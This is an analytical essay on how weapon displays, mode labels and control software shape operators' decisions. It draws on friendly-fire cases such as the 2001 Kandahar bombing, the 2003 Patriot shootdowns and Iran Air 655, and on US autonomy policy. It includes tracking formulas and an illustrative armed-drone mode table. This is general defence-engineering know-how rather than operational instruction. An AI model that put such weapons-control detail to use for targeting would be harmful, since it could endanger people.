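# Weapon displays and the software behind them: design, certification and accountability

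## How an operator sees and commands a weapon

An operator monitors and commands a modern weapon mostly through its human-machine interface, which consists of screens, controls, alerts and procedures. Someone at a missile console or a drone's control tablet rarely sees the target directly. Software shows them a symbol, a set of coordinates, a mode label or a confidence score. Other software, the control logic, determines what the weapon does next based on its state, its sensor data and the operator's inputs. When the interface and the control logic are inconsistent, an operator can act sensibly on everything the screen shows and still get a result that nobody intended.

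An early case involved a much simpler display than these. On 5 December 2001, near Kandahar in southern Afghanistan, a US B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on the American and Afghan soldiers its crew meant to support. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* describes what happened, drawing on survivors, local Afghans and unnamed defense officials. Taliban fighters still held ridges across a river, and a Special Forces commander called for airstrikes. An Air Force controller on the ground used a GPS receiver to help work out the target's coordinates, then changed the receiver's batteries. The unit automatically displayed its own location after a battery change, and he did not re-enter the target's coordinates. He radioed the displayed coordinates to the B-52, and the bomb landed among the people around him.

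The explosion killed three US soldiers, and *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds* (Rhem, 2001) reported 19 injured Americans. The number of Afghan dead is less certain. The *Defense Department Report, December 5* gave five, while a Pentagon spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times gave six that same day. Local fighters and a brother of Hamid Karzai, the Afghan leader whom the Americans were escorting, put it at about 25. The local figure is probably nearer the truth, since the US command's spokesman declined to challenge it and said, "We do not have good numbers." Flying glass cut Karzai, whose appointment as the country's interim leader was announced later that day.

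The deaths are better documented than the battery explanation. *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), published in the Washington Post, relied on one senior defense official, and the Los Angeles Times also relied on anonymous officials while the military inquiry was still open. If the officials were right, no equipment malfunctioned. The receiver correctly displayed its own position, and the bomb went where the crew sent it, but the controller misunderstood which position the numbers referred to.

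### From sensor to effect

In 2001 a man relayed the numbers on the screen to the aircraft by radio. In a more integrated weapon, software relays most of the data. One example is an air-defence battery with a radar and an aircraft coming towards it.

The radar first produces a sensor report: a range, a bearing and a time, each with some error. One report does not establish where the object is going or what it is. So the software builds a track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. It predicts where each object it already follows should be by now, and attaches the new report to whichever prediction fits best. In the simplest textbook scheme the prediction is

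predicted position = last position + velocity × elapsed time

and the update is

new position = predicted position + k × (reported position − predicted position),

where k, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the report gets against the prediction. If the software predicts a range of 10,000 metres, the radar reports 10,200 and k is 0.5, the track goes to 10,100 metres, which is neither what the software predicted nor what the radar measured. If no report arrives, the software may go on predicting for a while, and the track keeps moving with no fresh measurement behind it. If the software attaches a report to the wrong track, one aircraft can inherit another's identity.

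Software, a person or both then assign the track a category, such as friendly, hostile or unknown. They may use its speed, route, radar signature or reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query-and-reply system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The interface shows the category by the shape and colour of the track's symbol.

When the operator then presses a symbol, the console typically sends a track number, and the weapon acts on whatever object the software currently associates with that number, even though pressing the symbol feels like pointing at an aircraft. The engagement logic, the part of the control logic that governs firing, then checks whether the weapon has armed, the target is in range and the operator has consented. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, calls for a check of this kind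 on whether the weapon can complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it should terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator.

The weapon's effect comes last, and some weapons keep sensing after launch. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air before diving onto a target. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target even after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). After the link is lost, the operator's screen can show only the last data received and whatever the software extrapolates from it.

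The display is also software, and it changes the information that reaches it through this chain. It leaves some information out. For example, a console following 300 tracks may hide those beyond a certain range so that the operator can read the rest. It also simplifies what it shows. If the rule is to draw a red symbol whenever the software's score for "hostile" passes 50%, a track at 51% looks identical to one at 99%. The display also lags behind events. If the radar revisits each object every four seconds and processing takes one more, a symbol drawn at the last measured position can be five seconds old, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves 1,250 metres in that time. The designer can hide the lag by drawing the predicted position instead, which works well while the aircraft flies straight but less well when it turns.

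Designers made each of these choices, and the operator usually can't see them while working at the console. None of the choices is a defect in itself. An operator could not use a screen full of raw radar returns.

### Target, weapon and next action

An operator uses an interface to read the state of the target, the state of the weapon, and what the weapon will do next. A display mismatch is a difference between the truth and what the interface shows or implies about any of these. The definition includes what the interface implies because an accurate display can still mislead.

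The 2001 receiver is an example of a mismatch about the target. The coordinates on the screen were correct, but the controller took them for the enemy's position because of the task he was doing.

A weapon display can show the commanded state, which is what the operator told the system to do, or the confirmed state, which is what a sensor or independent check shows the system has done. If an operator presses "safe" and the screen immediately shows SAFE in green, it is showing the commanded state. If the radio link then drops the message, the launcher stays armed while the screen shows SAFE. A designer could make the label turn green when the operator presses the button, when the console sends the message, when the launcher acknowledges it, or when a sensor on the firing circuit detects that the circuit is open. Only the sensor reading confirms the state of the circuit. When the link is down,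 the accurate label is "unknown", preferably with the time of the last confirmation.

Comparing a weapon's commanded state with its confirmed state detects when the weapon has not carried out a command. This check would not have helped in 2001, because the bomb did carry out the command it was given.

The weapon's next action is harder to display than the other two. A sensor can, in principle, check where a target is or whether a circuit is open, but it cannot measure an action that has not happened yet. The interface has to derive that action from the control logic, and the result is usually conditional. For example, the weapon may be set to fire if the track crosses a line, unless the operator objects. A short label cannot express all of that. Suppose an operator reads "hold" as "do not fire", while the control logic treats it as "stay in this area" and leaves defensive fire switched on.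 The operator is then wrong about the next action even though the label matches the name in the code.

### Modes and mode confusion

That last example turns on the idea of a mode, a state of the software in which the same input or event produces a particular set of behaviours. The control logic can be written as a rule f that takes the current mode and an input, and gives back an action and the next mode:

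f(mode, input) = (action, next mode)

Directive 3000.09 uses a finer-grained term, "operating state", for any variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. Many operating states, such as different fuel levels, can fall within one mode because the weapon responds the same way in all of them. A mission label, such as "patrol" or "auto-engage", is the name the interface gives to a task or mode.

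Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode will do. In the terms above, the operator is wrong about either the mode or f. Better labelling can help an operator who is wrong about the mode. An operator who reads the label correctly but misunderstands the rule behind it needs a better label, better training or a simpler rule.

The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, shows how much can depend on the mode. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each engagement. Now suppose that a drone offers both arrangements as modes. In the approval mode, an operator who does nothing prevents the strike. In the supervised mode, an operator who does nothing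 allows it. Someone who is unsure about a target, and who wrongly believes the drone is waiting for approval, will hesitate, and the drone will fire. (There is no report of this happening with an Altius. The example only needs the two arrangements to exist.)

Mode confusion is hard to notice because two modes often respond the same way to most inputs. The drone in this example flies, searches and tracks the same way in both modes, so an operator could be wrong about the mode for hours without any sign of it until a target appears.

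Software can also change mode without a command from the user, for instance when a link fails or a component restarts. The 2001 receiver reportedly did this when its batteries were changed. Its screen had been showing a point the user had entered, but after the battery change it showed the receiver's own position. The user carried on as though it still showed the entered point.

### How US policy classifies autonomy

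US policy classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. The definitions here come from the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, so the wording may have changed.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let the operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, but it does not need the operator's permission to start one.

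| US category | Who selects the target | What happens if the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | The weapon engages nothing until the operator selects a target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | The engagement goes ahead, though the operator can still stop it |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | The engagement goes ahead |

The semi-autonomous category is broader than it sounds. The directive allows such a weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and home in. Software can produce everything the operator sees and choose when to fire, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the targets. How meaningful that selection is depends heavily on the display. The category also includes "fire and forget" munitions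 that lock on after launch. For these, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose, so "Target selected" on a screen records the operator's choice without showing what the seeker has found.

The word "intended" makes a weapon's classification depend on how it is used as well as what it can do. Just Security concludes that the Altius could run as an autonomous weapon but reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one, by design and by procedure. The classification of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, remains in dispute for a related reason. After a 2021 UN report on its use in Libya, some analysts called it fully autonomous, while its manufacturer maintains that a human operator performs its strikes. The interface needs to show the operator which category a weapon is in at a given time, because the airframe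 and the sales brochure can't settle that.

Just Security also criticizes the directive for leaving unclear how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group". This is only partly fair, because the directive's glossary gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example and explicitly excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. But the definition does not settle what happens when a group changes. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The formation the operator selected no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks.

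US policy also does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. That person makes the judgment before the weapon fires, based on what the displays show at the time.

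Some also argue that these definitions focus too narrowly on the munition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The 2001 strike gives some support to this concern, because the device that misled the controller was a handheld receiver, not part of the bomb or the bomber.

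### What the operator could know

Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care". Judging care means asking what they knew and what they could reasonably have found out, and for someone at a console most of that came through the interface. If the 2001 controller's training had covered battery changes, or if the screen had plainly labelled the numbers as the receiver's own position, he overlooked something he could have known. If neither was true, more of the responsibility falls on whoever chose that start-up behaviour and whoever issued the receiver without a warning. The Los Angeles Times notes that he belonged to a group with less training than the Air Force's combat controllers, but does not report what he had learned about the device. The same reasoning applies to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear whether the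 commander who approved the strike on the tank formation would bear command responsibility if the swarm went on to violate the laws of armed conflict. Any legal test of knowledge and fault would require establishing whether that commander had a display showing that the formation had scattered, and whether there was still time to call the swarm back.

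## Defining what each mode and mission label makes the weapon do

An operator can predict what a weapon will do under "patrol" or "hold" only if someone has written the rule down and the software follows it. A mode table can express the rule f(mode, input) = (action, next mode) in plain words that a programmer, an operator and a military lawyer can all check, with one row for each label on the interface.

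### Writing the table

Each row has five entries. The entry conditions are what must be true before the software accepts the mode. The permitted actions are what the weapon may do in that mode, including what it may do without a person's approval. Automatic transitions are mode changes that an event triggers, such as a low battery, without a command from the operator. The defaults are the modes the weapon is in after it restarts or loses its radio link. The last entry is the step at which a person must consent and what that consent covers.

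Whoever defines the modes should start from those in the code, because the software may have modes that no button on the screen selects. They should then list every event that can reach the software and record what it does in each mode. Four modes and ten events make a table of 40 cells. Most entries will be "nothing changes", but they are worth writing out, because an empty cell marks a case where the software will do something that nobody chose.

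The table below is for a fictional armed drone that can hover, carries small missiles and exchanges data with an operator's tablet by radio.

| Label | Entry conditions | Permitted actions | Automatic transitions | Lost link or restart | Human consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | Operator selects it; reliable position | Hover and track objects; no firing | Return at 25% battery | Lost link: Return after 60 seconds. Restart: Hold | No consent can release a shot |
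| Patrol | Operator selects it; route in memory; reliable position | Fly the route, track objects, propose targets; no firing | Hold at the end of the route; Return at 25% battery | Lost link: Return after 60 seconds. Restart: Hold | No consent can release a shot |
| Engage | Operator selects it for one track; working link; reliable position | Follow that track; fire one missile after consent | Hold after the shot, or after losing the track for 3 seconds | Lost link: Hold after 2 seconds, and consent lapses. Restart: Hold, and consent lapses | Operator approves a shot at that track; approval lasts 10 seconds |
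| Return | Operator selects it, or an automatic transition starts it; reliable position | Fly home and land; no firing | Land on the spot at 5% battery | Lost link: no change. Restart: Hold | No consent can release a shot |

Even this short table has two gaps, which would be easier to miss in code. The drone goes to Hold after a restart, but Hold requires a reliable position, which the satellite receiver may need some time to find. The table gives no mode for that interval. The Engage row also has no entry for a low battery, so it is unclear whether the drone breaks off at 25% or follows its target until it loses power and crashes.

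In this table, "hold" means that the drone stops and cannot fire its missiles. This definition was a choice, since the word fits two other rules just as well.

| What "hold" controls | Movement | Permission to fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | The drone stops and hovers | Stays as it was |
| Fire | The drone continues as before | Ends |
| Position and fire | The drone stops and hovers | Ends |

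Suppose the operator has approved a shot, then sees a bus pull up beside the target and presses "hold". If the label controls only position, the drone stops in mid-air and fires. If it controls only fire, the drone doesn't fire but keeps following its target, perhaps over a border. The operator probably wanted the drone to stop moving and hold fire, which happens only under the third rule, where the label controls both. A simple remedy is to use two labels, "hold position" and "hold fire", or to show movement and firing permission in separate fields on the screen. Whoever defines the label also has to decide what happens when the weapon leaves Hold. If the operator selects Engage again four seconds later, the old approval may still be in force unless the code has cancelled it.

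### Labels and failsafes in open-source autopilots

The public documentation for PX4 and ArduPilot, two free drone autopilots, shows what their mode labels make the software do. The modes discussed here govern flight, not weapons. PX4's *Flight Modes* defines Hold as hovering at the current GPS position and altitude, so the label covers only position. A manufacturer that puts a weapon on such a drone inherits that meaning and has to define separately what Hold means for firing.

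The same label can also produce different behaviour on different aircraft. In ArduPilot's *Flight Modes* for helicopters and multicopters, Loiter holds position and altitude. On a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air, ArduPilot's Loiter circles the point where the mode began. An operator who switches from a copter to a fixed-wing aircraft and selects Loiter beside a restricted area could send the aircraft into it. The number that represents a mode can also mean different things. According to MathWorks' *Flight Mode Mapping*, mode number 5 is Loiter on an ArduPilot copter but FBWA, a different mode, on an ArduPilot plane, so a ground station with the wrong vehicle type recorded will show the wrong mode name even when the aircraft reports the right number. Ordinary words can be misread too. ArduPilot's *Guided Mode* has the copter hover while "waiting for the next target", where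 "target" means a place to fly to rather than something to attack.

Depending on its settings, an aircraft in "Return" may fly home or to another safe point, and then hover, circle or land, according to PX4's *Return Mode*. Return may also be unavailable when the aircraft lacks a reliable position estimate. ArduPilot's *RTL mode* (RTL is "return to launch") explains that a pilot can arm a copter in a manual mode without such an estimate, but the autopilot will then reject a switch into RTL.

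A failsafe is an automatic transition that a fault triggers, and the owner usually chooses the action. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists Hold, Return, Land, Disarm, Terminate and no action as the options for a lost data link. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, the response to a lost ground-station link is optional, and the owner has to enable the response to lost radio control. Whether an aircraft comes home when it loses the link therefore depends on its settings at the time.

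The rule can change between versions while its name stays the same. An earlier edition of PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* applied the data-link failsafe only during a mission, and the later text drops that condition. PX4 also changed its rule for two failsafes that coincide. PX4's partly Chinese *安全配置(故障保护)* describes the older rule, which ignored the owner's chosen action for the second fault and left the outcome to separate code that might even put the vehicle into a manual mode. Under the current rule, in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the vehicle takes the more severe action, so it lands if the owner has chosen Return for one fault and Land for the other. An armed drone could then leave a loaded weapon in a field instead of bringing it home. A usable mode table therefore has to name the vehicle type, software version and parameter values it describes.

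An undated early wiki page, ArduPilot's *Flight Modes*, lists how ground stations displayed each mode. The autopilot's "Auto" mode appeared as "Loiter", which the page attributes to limits in the message protocol between aircraft and ground station. Someone reading "Loiter" would have expected the aircraft to stay in one place when it was in fact flying its programmed mission. The page is a weak source for anything current, but it shows that a display can receive a correct report from the aircraft and still show the wrong name.

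### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, the US Army's air- and missile-defence system, has two operating modes. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the modes for decades, describes both. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in busy airspace, and the early guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. The Army used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each engagement, and kept relying on it afterwards.

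At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, quoted in The Register's *Patriot missile*, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They launched in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and killed the two men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

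It is not certain which mode this battery was in. According to the UK summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that later precautions let Patriot "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that automatic was already normal. Both accounts could be right if the automatic setting covered only ballistic missiles, and Hawley refers to a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". What the crew saw is also less certain than the summary implies. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longstanding critic of Patriot, told The Register that the battery's data recorder had apparently not been running.

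Other Patriot screens were unreliable that week. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a battery, said operators saw ballistic missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16's instruments warned of a radar lock, and its pilot fired at a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic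 mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted position, found no ballistic missile there, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Written as entries in a mode table, the two rules were roughly these:

f(semi-automatic, launchers to ready) = (wait for authorisation, semi-automatic)

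f(automatic, launchers to ready) = (fire at a qualifying track, automatic)

Under the standby practice, the "ready" order had become the step that gave consent to fire, but its name still sounded like preparation. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, in the heat of the moment, what "ready" would do in that mode. A mode table and better training might have fixed the lack of knowledge, but a director who forgets under pressure needs a reminder on the screen at the time, such as a command button that reads "ready: will fire". Hawley does not report whether the director's console showed the batteries' mode, which matters a good deal in judging how far the display was at fault. Neither Hawley nor the Pentagon review reports how much time the director had.

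That review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defense secretary, which published a summary of a classified report. The board considered Patriot's defence against Iraqi missiles a substantial success. It warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns, but it found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". It also found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, whereas the war involved nine ballistic-missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control, with changes to software, displays and training to match. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Raytheon, told SpaceNews that the report showed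 the system had performed as designed. That may well be true of the F/A-18 launch sequence, which is a reason to examine the design.

The UK inquiry dealt only with the Tornado and found several contributory factors. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, and criteria based on what Iraq had would have been much tighter. The rules of engagement did not guard against a misclassified friendly aircraft. Training had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, and that a reply from it would have prevented the engagement.

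Hawley blames mostly the Army and the system's developers. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier account, traces both losses to "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automated functions and left operators whatever remained, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had already revealed misclassified tracks, but the findings did not reach training. An Army board judged the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training, yet also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and attributed the board's reasoning to hindsight bias. On the published facts, Hawley's view is more convincing, because the director gave an order whose ordinary meaning was harmless, under an arrangement that commanders had improvised within the previous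 ten days.

A good mode table is directly relevant to the F/A-18 loss, where an order had a meaning its sender did not intend. It would have done little to prevent the Tornado loss, because the launch crew seems to have understood what launching would do. The error in that case was in the track's identity.

### Commanded state and confirmed state

"Launchers ready" described the launchers correctly, but a label can fail more simply by showing an order as though it were a result. The standard example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to let pressure out of the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The control system had cut the power to the valve's actuator, which should have closed the valve, and a light on the control panel went out. The light indicated only the electrical signal to the valve, but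 the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a second valve on the same line, and part of the core melted.

The panel displayed the valve's commanded state, and an operator could not easily tell that. A position sensor on the valve would have supplied the confirmed state. The hot pipe beyond the valve was indirect evidence, but the valve had leaked before the accident and the operators had grown used to high readings. Indirect evidence is a poor substitute for a position sensor because people can usually find another explanation for it.

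The Tornado may have had a similar fault. The UK summary records that the navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times, but a switch's position shows only what the crew has commanded, not whether the equipment is working. Investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF responded to any query during the mission, and they learned that some of its power failures "may not be displayed to the crew". If a power failure was the cause, which the inquiry thought most likely, the crew flew home believing they were identifying themselves.

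The same problem arises when an autopilot rejects a mode change. A ground station that highlights "Return" as soon as the operator presses it will be wrong whenever the aircraft rejects the command because it lacks a reliable position. Even if the aircraft reports the new mode, it may not be flying home. Its changing position can confirm whether it is.

Confirmation takes time and a working link, which aren't always available. A mode table can still help if it contains time limits. Suppose the operator of the fictional drone approves a shot at 14:02:07, the tablet stops receiving data at 14:02:09, and the operator presses "hold" a second later. The tablet can't confirm that the drone received the command. But an approval lasts ten seconds, so if the code follows the table, the drone can't fire on it after 14:02:17. The two-second lost-link rule may end the approval sooner, but the link might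 have failed in one direction only, with the drone still receiving the tablet's signal. An accurate screen would read "hold sent, not confirmed; may fire until 14:02:17". That is more useful than a green HOLD or a bare "unknown" to someone trying to warn people near the target.

### Where human consent is enforced

Manufacturers and armed forces often summarise all this by calling a weapon "operator in the loop". Hawley defines in-the-loop control as a mode in which people keep key functions and make all or most decisions, whereas an operator on the loop only supervises. Industry uses the terms more loosely. In Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*, a speaker from Anduril describes a "human on the loop" who makes the final decisions on which targets to engage, which by Hawley's definitions is in the loop. It is more informative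 than either label to know what would physically or legally stop the weapon if the operator never consented, which could be the code, a setting or an order.

When the code enforces consent, the software cannot fire without an approval. According to its table, the fictional drone can fire only in Engage, and only within ten seconds of an approval for that track. Testing or formal proof is needed to establish that the code follows the table. If it does, "operator in the loop" means that this version of the software won't fire without an approval message. The operator may still have been looking at the wrong object, or had no time to think, or had no reason to doubt the symbol on the screen. If the Tornado battery was in semi-automatic mode, it had an operator in the loop in this strong sense, and that operator had a minute to decide.

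A configuration setting can also impose the consent requirement, so the same software can run with or without it. Patriot's choice between semi-automatic and automatic is such a setting. Anduril's Altius drone is probably another case, although the public accounts are not entirely consistent. According to Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), an NPR report, users can program the drone before take-off to search for and strike targets without a remote pilot. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, described an onboard "brain" able to "look for targets, identify targets and fly into those targets". In the same report, the company's chief executive said that AI weapons were "not about taking humans out of the loop".

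Four months earlier, Anduril had given a more restrictive account to TWZ's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024). The company said that its Lattice control software keeps a human in charge of key decisions, including the order to strike once the system has identified a target, and that onboard software then manages the final attack. In a 2023 demonstration, a soldier designated a missile site as hostile and authorised the strike. But TWZ also quotes Anduril as promising the operator "decisive control over tasking and terminal execution". This is hard to reconcile with software managing the end of the flight, unless the operator can still call off the attack. TWZ adds that an operator can control several Altius drones through government-owned software instead of Lattice, so a consent step in Lattice would not show that a drone under other software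 also requires consent.

These accounts may concern different models, customers or software versions. They are easiest to reconcile if the airframe can operate either way and someone chooses before the flight, which also fits Just Security's conclusion that design and procedure together hold the Altius to semi-autonomous use. On that reading, "operator in the loop" proves only that the drone has a setting in which the operator must approve each strike, not that the setting was on for a particular flight. To establish that, an investigator would need the setting's confirmed value from the drone itself, and would need to know who could change it and whether they could do so after launch. News that soldiers are using the weapon doesn't help much. Roaten (2026), in *US Army to fire armed LRPF from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*, reports that a US soldier operated an Altius-700M during the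 exercise African Lion 26, but "operated" is compatible with either setting.

The requirement for consent may also exist only as an order, with software that will fire without it. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. By Hawley's account, this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. In such cases "operator in the loop" means only that an order exists. The crew may not have time to carry it out, or a colleague's routine command may set off the weapon first, as "bring your launchers to ready" did. Hawley writes that for about 20 years Patriot and similar systems had worked under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and that officials would declare it met when it meant little more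 than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

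## Checking what a target symbol is based on

An operator approves a shot based on a symbol, and that decision can be no more reliable than the evidence behind the symbol. Much of that evidence comes from elsewhere, such as another ship's radar, a transponder reply or a colleague's guess. A US cruiser in 1988 and an Iranian missile unit in 2020 each shot down an airliner that was climbing normally on its assigned route. Each crew's radar was tracking the aircraft well, but the crew misidentified it.

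### From several reports to one track

A warship or air-defence network usually has several sensors, so its software must decide whether two reports concern the same object. A common test compares the distance between the reports with the sensors' typical errors:

d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two measured positions, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors. If d² falls below a set limit, often about 9, the software treats the reports as one object and merges them, giving more weight to the more accurate sensor:

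merged position = (σ₂²x₁ + σ₁²x₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose one radar puts an aircraft at 20.0 nautical miles with a typical error of 0.1, and another puts it at 20.4 with a typical error of 0.3. Then d² is 1.6, and the merged track puts the aircraft at 20.04 nautical miles.

This arithmetic relies on an accurate pointing direction for each sensor. If one is wrong, the software may show one aircraft as two, or merge reports of two different aircraft. The arithmetic also relies on the reports being independent. If a second ship only repeats what the first one sent, it adds no evidence, but the merged track will look better supported.

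Every ship also needs to call the object by the same name. On Link 11, the data link that US and allied ships shared in the 1980s, each ship had its own block of four-digit track numbers (Dotterway, 1992, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*). A ship that found a new contact gave it a number from its block and kept its position up to date for the other ships. Aegis, the combat system on the newest US cruisers at the time, also compared its own tracks with those arriving over the link. When two matched, Aegis could adopt the other ship's number and release its own for reuse, without alerting the operator. The computer also gave each track an internal number that never changed, but operators couldn't see it.

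Identity is the last part of the symbol to check and often has the weakest evidence behind it. An encrypted IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply or a threatening flight path is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, as the Tornado shootdown showed. Airliners, for example, carry no military IFF and so never send an encrypted reply.

### What the categories mean

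The US standard for military symbols, MIL-STD-2525, and its NATO counterpart, APP-6, define the categories in words. They leave each command to decide how much evidence is enough, so the last column below lists typical evidence rather than fixed requirements.

| Category | What it means | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Belongs to one's own side or an ally | Encrypted IFF reply, or the unit's own position report |
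| Assumed friend | Probably a friend, without proof | Took off from a friendly base, or follows an agreed return route |
| Neutral | Supports neither side | Civil transponder code that matches a flight plan, or a visual check |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it and could not identify it | Missing or contradictory evidence |
| Suspect | May be hostile | Origin, course, behaviour or radar emissions that fit an enemy |
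| Hostile | Declared an enemy | Positive identification, or a hostile act or hostile intent |

Another label, "pending", covers a track that nobody has evaluated yet. In recent versions of the standard, a suspect has the same frame as a hostile but with a broken outline, so the two symbols look similar even though the evidence behind them differs greatly.

A local order can also make a category meaningless. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), US ships in the Persian Gulf had orders to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The label required no evidence except the place of take-off, so an airliner got it as readily as a fighter. The general commanding US forces in the region ordered a correction afterwards. Software on the cruiser Vincennes would also automatically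 label certain very high and fast tracks "assumed enemy", so a label on its screens could come from a standing order, a software rule or somebody's judgement.

An operator should be able to find out what source a symbol is based on, how old the information is, how certain it is, and which person or system assigned the identity. The operator needs to be able to check position and identity separately, because a position can be one second old while the identity shown beside it is based on a single radio reply from four minutes ago. This is roughly what happened on the USS Vincennes.

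### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late from an airport that served both military and civil aircraft. It stayed inside its airway and climbed steadily. About seven minutes after take-off, Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. Iran and some of the families later sued.

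The ship's main system recorded only one kind of IFF reply from the airliner, Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But a separate indicator briefly showed the identification supervisor a Mode II reply, a military type, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry traced this to the indicator's reception window, which was set to an aircraft's position when an operator selected it and did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor left the window near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at the airport.

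Another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on a large screen. A colleague queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but the crew went on calling it an F-14. One officer told the captain it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. A more useful tag would have read "F-14? One Mode II reply, not repeated", followed by the minutes since that reply, but it would not have fitted within the screen's 24-character limit.

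The crew's belief about altitude is harder to explain. The ship's tapes recorded the airliner at 10,000 feet when it was 20 nautical miles away, 11,000 feet at 15 miles and 12,950 feet at 10 miles, when the ship fired its first missile. But an air controller recalled 7,700 feet at 15 miles. The operator who had been radioing warnings on the military frequency recalled 7,800 feet at 10 miles and said, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

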